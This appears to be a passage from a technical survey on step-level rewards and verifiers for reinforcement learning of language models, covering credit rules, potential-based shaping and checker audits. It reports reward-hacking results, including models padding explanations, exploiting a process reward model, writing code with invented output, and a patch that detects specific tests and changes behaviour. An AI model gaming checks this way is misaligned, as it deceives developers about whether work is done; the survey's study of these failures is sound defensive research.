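| Accuracy | Exact for the question the program asks, but a translation can change that question | Measures one model's chance of success, with noise, and can approve false steps | A prediction that gets worse on harder or unfamiliar reasoning |
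| Cost | Often milliseconds or seconds per check, after someone has written the rules or formal statement | Several completions for every step | Labels for training, then anything from a single probability to a long analysis per step |
| Exposure to optimisation | The policy can exploit gaps in the rules or in the translation | The policy can keep bad reasoning that still leads to right answers | The policy can exploit any kind of text that the judge overrates |

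## Turning step verdicts into training credit

After a checker judges a step, training applies a number, called credit, to the step's tokens. A developer can check every step correctly and still assign credit badly. For example, Pronesti and colleagues checked each answer in a medical assessment but gave GRPO only one total per trace, so every token in a trace got the same advantage. They also tried DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, in their formulation, multiplies the trace's advantage by a weight for each token. No weight is negative, so a wrong answer in a high-scoring trace can't get a negative advantage.

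Zhang defines a step's credit as the average difference in final reward when the same policy continues from that step and from an alternative taken in the same state. A verdict on the step doesn't determine this difference, because a step can be true without affecting the result or false without doing harm. Developers therefore need a rule for turning verdicts into credit.

### Five rules for spreading rewards

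Let $r_k$ be the reward for step $k$ in a trace of $n$ steps, and $C_k$ the credit that step receives. The main options are:

- One sum per trace: $C_k = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$, the same for every step.
- The step's own reward: $C_k = r_k$.
- The sum from that step onward: $C_k = r_k + \gamma r_{k+1} + \gamma^2 r_{k+2} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, can make later rewards count less.
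- The worst remaining step: $C_k = \min(r_k, \dots, r_n)$ up to and including the worst step of the trace, and 0 after it.
- The change in value, which earlier sections called progress: $C_k = V(s_k) - V(s_{k-1})$, where $V(s)$ is the chance of success from state $s$.

Suppose trace A has the verdicts +1, +1, −1 and a wrong answer worth 0, while trace B has +1, +1, +1 and a right answer worth 1. Adding each trace's verdicts and answer reward gives A a total of 1 and B a total of 4. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so GRPO gives every token of A −1 and every token of B +1. The next three rows of the table use only the step verdicts, before subtracting any baseline. For the last row, assume the chance of success starts at 50% and rises to 60% and then 80% in both traces, then ends at 0% in A and 100% in B.

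| Rule | Trace A, steps 1 to 3 | Trace B, steps 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One sum, normalised | −1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, +1 |
| Own reward | +1, +1, −1 | +1, +1, +1 |
| Sum onward, γ = 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Worst remaining step | −1, −1, −1 | 1, 0.67, 0.33 |
| Change in value | +0.1, +0.2, −0.8 | +0.1, +0.2, +0.2 |

Own-step credit and the change in value both reward A's two sound steps and penalize its mistake. But own-step credit doesn't depend on what a step leads to, so A's second step would still get the full +1 if it were a true statement that led the model into a dead end.

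With the onward sum, a step's credit depends on both the verdicts that follow it and its position. B's first step gets 3 and its last gets 1 only because more steps follow the first. Subtracting the average credit at each position (2, 1 and 0) removes the effect of position, but every step of A then gets −1 and every step of B gets +1, exactly as with a single sum. The onward sum does better when the mistake comes earlier. If A's verdicts were +1, −1, +1, the same subtraction would give A's steps −1, −1 and 0, so the sound step after the mistake would not be penalized.

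### Crediting the worst step

The sum of verdicts also grows with the length of the trace. If the model adds two true steps to B that make no progress, such as restatements of the question, B's total rises from 3 to 5. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer traces or a delayed ending. Giving a bonus only once per milestone stops it from accumulating, though it can still change which trace scores best.

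In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum of step rewards with the minimum, which extra steps can't raise. Their method, PURE, takes its step rewards from a PRM. Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its lowest step score, and Cheng and colleagues wanted to train models toward the same goal.

To apply the rule with ordinary software, which sums rewards onward, they first rescale each reward:

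$$r_k^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_k$$

The fraction is a weight that is largest for the lowest reward, and a smaller $T$ shifts more of the weight to that reward. As $T$ approaches 0, a single worst step keeps its whole reward and every other reward becomes 0. The onward sum then equals the worst reward for every step up to that one. In trace A, $T = 1$ gives credits of −0.57, −0.68 and −0.79, while $T = 0.1$, which the researchers used in training, gives about −1 for all three. The three steps in trace B have equal rewards, so each keeps a third of its reward, and the onward sums are the 1, 0.67 and 0.33 in the table.

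A's sound steps therefore get as much blame as its mistake. Cheng and colleagues defend this by arguing that those steps led the model to the bad one, and they point out that an outcome reward does the same. The rule protects only the steps after the worst one.

The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 8,000 problems. When each step's credit was the sum of the process reward model (PRM) scores from that step onward, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. The PRM gave high scores to steps in which the model set out its approach, and summing the scores magnified that preference until the model planned without solving anything.

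With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and the model reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from known answers alone. It matched the accuracy of answer-only training on MATH problems in about 30% as many updates. Without known answers, however, the policy began to exploit the PRM at about update 270.

Using the PRM on all problems and known answers on a tenth of them gave an average score of 53.3% across five tests. Nearly all of the gain over using either reward alone came from one small competition test, where the combination scored 82.5% and each reward alone scored 60.0%. On the other four tests, the three versions averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The combination also scored highest with two other starting models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points, so it probably helps, but by less than the 53.3% average suggests.

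### Which tokens carry the credit

A step can contain hundreds of tokens, so training needs a rule for which tokens get the step's credit. VinePPO gives the same credit to every token in the step. Kim and Yun put it on the first token of each Lean tactic, which worked best in their tests, while Cheng and colleagues put it on the step's last token.

A reward placed on a step's last token counts toward every token in that step and in earlier steps when the software sums rewards from each token onward. A reward on the first token would count toward that token and the earlier steps, but not the rest of its own step. Kim and Yun add their tactic credit directly to the first token's advantage, so it affects only that token.

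Spreading credit over every token gives long steps more influence unless the developer corrects for length. A 200-token step contributes twenty times as many terms to the update as a 10-token step with the same verdict.

The baseline can also bias the model toward a certain number of steps. Cheng and colleagues found that subtracting an average reward per step penalized traces with more steps, even when total rewards were equal. The model learned to write its whole solution as one step, so the PRM had no intermediate steps to check. They fixed this by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length allowed instead of each trace's length.

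### Why value differences cancel

The change in value handles empty steps in a different way from the minimum. Restating the question leaves B's chance of success at 80%, so each restatement earns 0 and the total stays at 0.5. The same holds for any trace, as writing out three steps makes clear:

$$[V(s_1)-V(s_0)] + [V(s_2)-V(s_1)] + [V(s_3)-V(s_2)] = V(s_3)-V(s_0)$$

Each middle value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For $n$ steps, the total is

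$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[V(s_k)-V(s_{k-1})\right] = V(s_n)-V(s_0)$$

The credits for a mistake and its correction also cancel out. If the mistake lowers the chance of success from 80% to 50% and the correction restores it to 80%, the two steps receive −0.3 and +0.3.

The value differences across a trace add up to its final value minus its starting value, because the intermediate values cancel. All traces on one problem start from the same state, and a finished trace has a value of 1 or 0, so this total ranks traces exactly as the final answer does. Value differences are therefore useful only if each step is credited with its own. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a trained model's scores. Under GRPO, the differences between successive scores add up to the score of the finished response, so only that last score matters.

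Rewarding the value itself instead of its change brings back the padding problem. The values after B's three steps add up to 0.6 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.4, and adding two empty steps while the value is 0.8 raises the sum to 4.0. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that such rewards can mislead training even when every trace has the same length. In their example task, total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the policy that maximizes value rewards gets a total reward at least 1/3 below the best possible. By contrast, if the developer can compute the change in value exactly, the policy that maximizes it also maximizes the original reward, whichever policy supplies the completions.

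### Potential-based shaping

Badly placed bonuses caused problems long before language models. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a simple numerical example of the same mistake. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, one move forward and one back earn −1 + 3 − 1 = +1, and the agent can repeat them forever.

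Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The developer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal. With $\gamma = 1$, moving away now subtracts the 3 that moving forward added, so the total reward for the loop is −2.

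Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved a converse, that no other form of bonus can guarantee this without further knowledge of the task. The first part follows from the same cancellation as before. With discounting, the bonuses in a trace of $n$ moves add up as follows:

$$F(s_0,s_1) + \gamma F(s_1,s_2) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}F(s_{n-1},s_n) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

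When the final state has a potential of 0, the total is just $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the policy can't change its starting state. The guarantee requires several conditions, some of which later researchers made explicit:

- The original reward stays in place, and training maximizes its expected total together with the bonuses.
- The potential depends only on the state and stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an extension to changing potentials, in which each difference uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the updated one for the state it enters.
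- Final states have a potential of 0, or at least one that the policy's actions can't affect.
- With $\gamma = 1$, every trace must eventually end. With $\gamma < 1$, a trace may continue forever if the potential is bounded.

The value differences in the example are a case of potential-based shaping, where $\Phi$ is the chance of success, $\gamma$ is 1 and finished traces have a potential of 0. B's first two steps earn +0.1 and +0.2 from shaping. Its last step earns the reward for the right answer minus the potential before it, 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. A's last step earns 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. These are the credits in the table, so value differences already contain the outcome reward.

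Under Kim and Yun's potential-based ideal, the potential would rise with each valid tactic and collapse at the first error, so the error would get one penalty and later tactics would get no reward or penalty. The tactic rewards they used also penalize every tactic after the error.

Shaping can keep the best policy unchanged without making it easier to find. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compared two potentials for an agent that sees only the squares around it as it crosses a small grid with a line of lava. One potential used the length of the shortest open path to the goal, and the other used the straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles. The first made learning faster than no shaping. The second gave no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. A poor estimate of a reasoning step's value could slow training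 in the same way, even when the set-up satisfies every condition of the theorem.

### How training software breaks the guarantee

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can turn a tiny bonus into a large advantage. Wang (2026) studied this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, using agents in the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next, and a program scored the prediction. The reward was the change in that score times a coefficient λ of 0.1. Because the intermediate scores cancel when the changes are summed, these rewards could shift a trace's total by at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task.

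When every trace in a group fails, however, the bonuses may be the only difference between them. If $s_i$ is the sum of the score changes in trace $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \text{mean}(\lambda s)}{\text{std}(\lambda s)} = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}$$

When every trace in a group fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's coefficient. Two failed traces with bonuses of 0.01 and 0.03 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two with bonuses of 0.001 and 0.003. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the agent's final success rate was at most 1% each time. In the household runs that collapsed, the agents settled into situations they could predict almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of training without the bonus.

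The software also normalised each step's reward separately, in a pool of up to 200 steps per group, so it never used the sum in which the differences cancel. Ng and colleagues' theorem wouldn't have applied anyway, because the potential scored the agent's own predictions and so depended on the policy. Both features are easy to reproduce by accident with completion estimates, which also change as the policy learns. Fan and colleagues' decision-model rewards, which helped in the same household tasks, are partly protected because their formula never divides by less than 0.1, which limits how much it can magnify small differences.

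*TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, checks the model's answer before and after a tool call and rewards the change in correctness. This reward has the potential-based form, but TACO applies it to whole traces under GRPO's normalization, and the check only approximates the state's value. The paper therefore uses the theorem on potential-based rewards to argue that the design is sound, and appropriately does not claim that the best policy stays the same.

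Clipping is another way to lose the guarantee. Some developers keep the reward for a rise in value and replace the penalty for a fall with 0:

$$F(s,s') = \max(0,\; \Phi(s') - \Phi(s))$$

If the reward counts increases in the chance of success but not decreases, a mistake that lowers the chance from 80% to 50% brings no penalty, while correcting it earns +0.3. The model can therefore gain reward by making mistakes and fixing them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested such a bonus in 20 runs, and none of the agents learned the task. Rewarding only new highs, as the information-gain reward described earlier does, prevents this loop.

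Look-ahead bonuses prevent the cancellation by counting the same gain several times. In the earlier example of Yue and colleagues' rule, accuracy rose by 0.6 but the step rewards added up to 1.31, so idle steps placed just before a gain increase the total.

The end of the trace can also cause problems. *PhysEDA* (2026), on circuit design, restates the theorem but notes that in its task the bonus depends on the final layout, so the bonus can change which layout scores best. Similarly, when a PRM is the potential, leaving its score for the finished solution in the total rewards the policy for writing endings the PRM overrates.

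*SHAPE* deliberately gives up the guarantee. It applies a lower discount factor $\gamma$ to longer segments of reasoning, so a segment that leaves the chance of success unchanged at $\Phi$ incurs a penalty of $(1-\gamma)\Phi$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the penalty is 0.045 when the chance is 90% but only 0.005 when it is 10%. The model therefore loses little reward for exploring when success is unlikely, and more for rambling when success is nearly certain. This is a reasonable trade if the developer wants short solutions, since the original reward gives no credit for brevity.

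### Combining step and outcome rewards

Most methods keep an outcome reward, and Pronesti and colleagues' model did far worse without one. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\, R_{\text{steps}}$$

The step part of the reward can outweigh the answer. With α = 1 and verdicts of +1 or −1, a failed trace with six sound steps and one mistake scores 5, while the successful trace B scores only 4. Averaging the verdicts keeps the step part between −1 and 1, so any α below 0.5 ensures that a right answer scores more than a wrong one. However, Wang's results show that GRPO can cancel even a very small weight when all the answers in a group are wrong.

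Normalizing outcome and step rewards separately avoids the need to choose a scale. In one version that Cheng and colleagues tested, the software subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation for each kind of reward, then adds the results. This gives both kinds equal influence even when the step rewards barely differ. Suppose a right trace has a step total of 2.9 and a wrong one has 3.0. The outcome advantages are +1 and −1 and the step advantages are −1 and +1, so both traces get 0. If the software instead subtracts the other trace's reward and doesn't divide, the right trace gets 1 for its outcome and −0.1 for its steps, a total of +0.9. Cheng and colleagues chose a method of this second kind for their main experiments, citing its performance, speed and stability.

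A third option is to use step rewards only where the outcome gives no information. *Save the Good Prefix* does this for each trace, scoring the early steps only if the final answer is wrong. A developer could also do it for each group, using step rewards only when every answer is wrong. This would leave the outcome reward unchanged wherever it can distinguish traces. However, an unreliable checker would determine the whole reward on the hardest problems, where its errors are most likely. In groups with mixed results, the group rule would also give no credit to the sound steps in failed traces.

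### Whether outcome data could be enough

All these rules assume that training needs information about individual steps. Jia and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, traces with only total rewards contain nearly as much useful information as traces with a reward for every step. Their procedure fits a function that assigns a reward to each step, so that the predicted rewards in each trace add up to the recorded total. An ordinary learning algorithm can then use the fitted rewards.

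For traces of $H$ steps, the error in estimating a policy's total reward is, up to a constant, at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of traces, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes that action in that state to how often the policy that collected the data did. If $C$ stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many traces for the same bound. That is a large increase, but growth at this rate is far slower than the exponential growth researchers had feared.

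The result is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel out. A function that overrates one step by 0.5 and underrates the next by 0.5 still predicts the right total. But if many traces pass through the same state, the fitted rewards have to add up correctly for every combination of beginning and ending, which leaves much less room for such errors.

That argument needs four main assumptions:

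- One fixed policy collected all the traces independently, before training began.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The recorded outcome is the sum of the true step rewards.
- The data cover the states and actions that the new policy will use.

Coverage is the hardest condition to satisfy for language models. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two choices, the old policy picked at random, and the new policy always takes the first. If all traces reach the same state after each step, the new policy takes each action at most twice as often as the old one, so $C$ is 2. But a language model's state includes everything it has written, so two traces that differ at one step never reach the same state again. The last state then identifies the whole trace, and $C$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states reduces to coverage of whole traces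 when each token is an action. Their bound is more informative for tasks such as puzzles or robotics, where different routes lead to the same position.

The assumption about sums also limits what we can learn about individual steps from the fitted rewards. When the outcome records only whether the answer is right, a function that gives all the reward to the last step fits the data perfectly. That function can be used to train a policy that answers correctly, but it contains no information about whether the earlier steps were true.

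Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed advantage of step rewards probably comes from weaknesses in the algorithms that learn from outcomes. They do not settle the case where the policy keeps collecting new traces, as it does in GRPO and VinePPO. VinePPO's advantage over GRPO on mathematics still fits their view, since both methods are rewarded only for final answers.

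## Testing a checker before training on it

Stepwise rewards depend on a checker's verdicts, but the checker can pass a wrong step (a false acceptance) or flag a correct one (a false rejection). Papers often call these errors false positives and false negatives, respectively. Developers can measure both before training by running the checker on traces whose quality they already know.

### Small error rates over many steps

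Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it flags at least one step in a flawless 30-step trace is

$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

For 100 steps, the chance is 87%. To keep the 30-step figure below 5%, the checker could reject at most 0.17% of correct steps.

The harm from false flags depends on how training uses the checker's verdicts. If each step's credit depends only on its own verdict, a correct 30-step trace loses credit for 0.6 steps on average. Under the first-error rule, it loses credit for 7.7 steps on average, about a quarter of the trace, because a false flag also removes credit from every later step.

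When mistakes are rare, many of a checker's flags are wrong even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and the checker catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags on average 45 of the 50 wrong steps and 47.5 of the 950 correct ones, so about 49% of its flags are right.

Training may still work with such a checker. In the Sokoban experiment with swapped verdicts, the best moves earned $1 - 2p$ more on average than other moves. If a checker falsely accepts at rate $a$ and falsely rejects at rate $b$, the difference becomes $1 - a - b$, which is 0.85 here.

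The chance of at least one false acceptance grows with the number of attempts. If a model writes eight traces with one mistake in each, a checker that misses 10% of mistakes has a 57% chance of accepting at least one of them. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that trace an advantage of +2.65. Such errors average out over training unless the checker keeps making the same error.

Real checker errors tend to cluster. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. Because of clustering, fewer traces contain a false flag than the formula predicts, but some problems get false verdicts repeatedly.

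### An exact score for the reasons a model gives

To measure the harm a flawed checker does, researchers need to know the true quality of every trace. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* obtains it from access-control policies, which in this case are rules for allowing or blocking AI agents' requests to use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, which gives 124,416 possible combinations. A program can compute the policy's decision for all of them.

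The model receives a request, the policy and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences. A program then finds which features the explanation cites. A set of features is a sufficient reason if their values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features have, and it is minimal if leaving out any feature would lose that guarantee. For example, if a policy blocks every request that sends passwords to a public website, the passwords and the public destination are a minimal reason for blocking such a request.

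Let $E$ be the set of cited features, $M$ a minimal reason and $R$ all the features that appear in any minimal reason. The score combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that matter, with recall $C$, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers:

$$P = \frac{|E \cap R|}{|E|}, \qquad C = \max_M \frac{|E \cap M|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

The program deducts points for excessive length or a wrong decision. In one late-training example, the model cited eight features, but only three of them mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, which gave a score of 0.55. It would have scored 1 if it had cited only those three.

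The researchers then made seven kinds of flawed checker:

- **Outcome-only** checks only that the explanation states the right decision.
- **Sufficiency** checks whether the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision, and ignores irrelevant ones.
- **Recall-only** uses $C$ without $P$.
- **Noise** misreads whether the explanation cites each feature, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
- **Coarse categories** treats related features as the same.
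- **Outdated policy** lacks one of the rules.
- **Language-model judge** has a Claude Haiku model identify the cited features.

Each explanation gets a single reward, so the experiment tests how to check reasons, not how to assign credit to separate steps.

### What the audit measured

Before training, the researchers wrote six types of explanation for each of 60 requests. Each type gave either a complete minimal reason, half of that reason, all ten features, only irrelevant features, no reasons, or the wrong decision. The researchers used these explanations to measure two properties of each checker.

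Selection error is how often a checker gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. Choosing at random gives a selection error of 0.5. Optimism is the checker's score minus the true score, averaged over explanations, so a positive value means the checker overrates explanations on average.

The outcome-only checker had a selection error of 0.504, because good and bad explanations usually contain the same decision. The sufficiency checker had an error of 0.208, because it does not penalize explanations for including irrelevant features. Removing one important rule from the policy changed 10% of decisions but produced a selection error of only 0.042. A checker can therefore make many wrong decisions and still rank most explanations correctly.

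### What happened in training

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 updates with each checker. The table shows the model's true quality on 96 cases from policies it had not trained on. Before training, this was 0.731. The selection errors and optimism come from a second audit, which used the training policies. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Checker | Selection error | Optimism | True quality after training | Updates with no signal |
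|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
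| Outdated policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

Training on the exact score raised mean true quality to 0.871. With the sufficiency checker, the reported score reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667, because the model padded its explanations with irrelevant features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations still became shorter, so a length limit wouldn't have caught the padding.

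Outcome-only training failed for a different reason. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so the rewards within a group were usually equal, and 137 of the 150 updates provided no training signal.

In its single run, the judge did about as well as the exact score, which was better than the researchers had informally expected. At the start of training it gave an average of 0.884 to explanations worth 0.731, which suggested that the model would exploit it, but the audit had found few ranking errors.

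Pessimistic checkers, which underrate explanations on average, weren't always safer. A checker with 15% noise lowered quality almost as much as the sufficiency checker did. Errors add up over features as they do over steps, so this noise rate corrupts about 80% of explanations. But the noisy checker underestimated the model's quality, so its reports did not hide the decline.

For the runs with flawed checkers, the researchers fitted a formula for damage, meaning the loss of true quality compared with exact training:

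$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of updates with a signal. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The researchers fitted the formula after seeing the results, so those runs don't test its predictions.

The size of the damage did not replicate. Training on the sufficiency checker lowered quality by 0.218 on average in the original runs, but by 0.017 to 0.096 in ten later runs with different software, two models and various settings. Quality fell in all ten, though in three the drop was within two standard errors of zero. Under the settings closest to the original, the sufficiency checker lowered quality by 0.083 and 0.093, while 15% noise lowered it by less than 0.02. The audit can therefore be used to identify a risk that a model will pad its explanations, but not to predict how much quality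 it will lose.

The researchers trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters, and all the training results above concern one kind of task. They also tried to train on real public policies, but the task was too easy and most updates had no signal. On five other real policies, the model trained to pad had the highest average score of the six versions tested, though the differences were within the margin of error. It cited almost everything, which still earned a high combined score on those policies even though a program computes that score exactly.

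### Random errors and repeated errors

Some studies find that models tolerate a lot of checker noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs while randomly reversing test results. Reversing every result in up to 20% of groups left the model's average score within one point of the 0.890 it reached without noise, and reversing them in 30% lowered it by about two points. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and the loss at 20% could be almost three points.

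Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If 20% of groups are reversed, the average update still points in the right direction but shrinks to 0.6 of its normal size. Errors in individual answers also change which answers look best within a group. Reversing 10% of individual answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Step checking is closer to this second case because an error usually affects one step, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to how much error is acceptable in a step checker.

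Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time, and they say their controlled tests don't cover persistent mistakes. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was only 0.704. The judge's rewards kept rising while true performance fell.

A systematic error depends on a property of the response, so a model can learn to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) created such errors in the checking of addition and subtraction problems by accepting any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it but mostly kept calculating correctly. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and invented the output. Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an exact checker.

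Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the average advantage an exact checker would give responses that contain the trigger word. If those responses are usually worse than the rest, rewarding the word works against correct calculation. Training collapsed when such a harmful trigger was common at the start, while rare harmful triggers tended to disappear.

A checker's initial error rate doesn't reliably predict how good the trained model will be. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a fixed distance of the right one. Accepting only those above the right answer, or only those below it, led to fewer false acceptances at the start but a worse model, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

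False rejections were less harmful in these experiments. One model, trained with a checker that rejected every answer it classified as English, learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But a model can't learn from a certain kind of valid solution if the checker rejects every example of it.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of error matters more than its rate, and that random errors mostly slow learning. They report exceptions, including one model whose training collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. Almost all the training studies they reviewed used Qwen models, mostly on mathematics, so there is no good basis for naming an error rate that is safe in general.

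### Tests that accept wrong programs

A code checker can accept an incorrect program, such as the Fibonacci function in the first section, which passes its tests by storing the three answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* overlooks such programs when it describes checkers for mathematics and code as exact.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software. A language model tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan counted a success only if the patch also behaved differently from the reference fix when run. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. One patch detected when two specific test functions were running and changed its behaviour for them.

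A patch that behaves differently from the reference isn't always wrong, since a bug can have several valid fixes. With the stronger attacker, the difference appeared on an input mentioned in the bug report in only 21.8% of tasks. Rajan also examined 873 patches from a dataset used to train a coding agent, all of which had passed their tests but differed from the reference. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, and comparisons with a second reviewer gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person checked these labels.

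In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) tested whether accepting wrong programs harms training. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python tasks with two sets of tests, using five random seeds for each. One set was the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 additional tests per task instead. The original, weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but performance on new tasks differed by only 0.20 points.

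Chuyifei Zhang found that about half of the answers that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones were wrong. The same wrong outputs appeared before training, and their share didn't grow. The model seems to have kept some existing mistakes without learning to exploit gaps in the tests. This is reassuring for small models trained for 400 updates, but Rajan's results suggest that a more capable model could find many more gaps.

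### Checks that can only find errors

Failing a test is good evidence that a program is wrong, but passing is weaker evidence that it is right. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 67% of the solutions that passed the public tests on three programming benchmarks were wrong. For logic puzzles with only basic checks, the figure was 73% to 78%.

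Their method makes rejected answers less likely but never directly rewards accepted ones. The penalty on a rejected answer shrinks once the model gives that answer a lower probability than a reference model does. The method also multiplies each penalty by $c/G$, where $c$ is the number of answers that passed out of the $G$ in the group. With four passes among 16 answers, the 12 rejected answers get a quarter of the full penalty. If none pass, the method makes no update, because there is no accepted answer to indicate what the model should do instead.

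The method raised the average share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO. But on one programming benchmark, single-attempt accuracy was only 26.9% with the method, compared with 37.2% with GRPO. The method seems better suited to generating many candidates than to making a single answer reliable.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to whole answers, but many step checks, such as recomputing a line of algebra, are also more trustworthy when they reject than when they accept. Translating prose into Lean can reverse this. In *LeanPRM*, rejections were less trustworthy than acceptances, so a method that penalizes only rejected steps would be a poor fit. A developer needs to measure how often a checker wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects steps before choosing which verdicts to train on.

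### An audit procedure

A developer can adapt the access-control audit to a step checker:

1. **Define true quality.** Decide whether the reward is for true steps, useful steps or both. Without this decision, nobody can say whether a padded trace deserves a lower score.
2. **Build probe traces.** Start with correct solutions and make versions with an early error, a late error, useless true steps and a false step that still leads to the right answer. Include unusual valid methods and self-corrections. Add traces from the model that will be trained, because invented examples may miss its habits.
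3. **Test the software.** Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, recommends stress-testing the checker for ordinary programming bugs, such as accepting the first number in a response as the answer. Running a stricter version on the same responses helps find them.
4. **Measure the errors.** Calculate false acceptances, false rejections, selection error and optimism, and report them separately for each type of probe. The sample has to be large enough. To show with 95% confidence that the false-rejection rate is below 2%, the checker has to accept about 150 correct steps without a mistake.
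5. **Fix the checker and test it again.** Use new probes, and make sure the fix still accepts known correct work. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to repair weak test suites failed on the reference solution.
6. **Run a short pilot.** Count the groups in which every reward is equal, and have people or a slower exact checker score a sample of the new traces. The model may already have found errors that the probes missed.

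The scores below are invented to show the calculation in the fourth step.

| Probe | True quality | Checker's score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sound solution with useless steps | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Right answer from a false step | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Early error and wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

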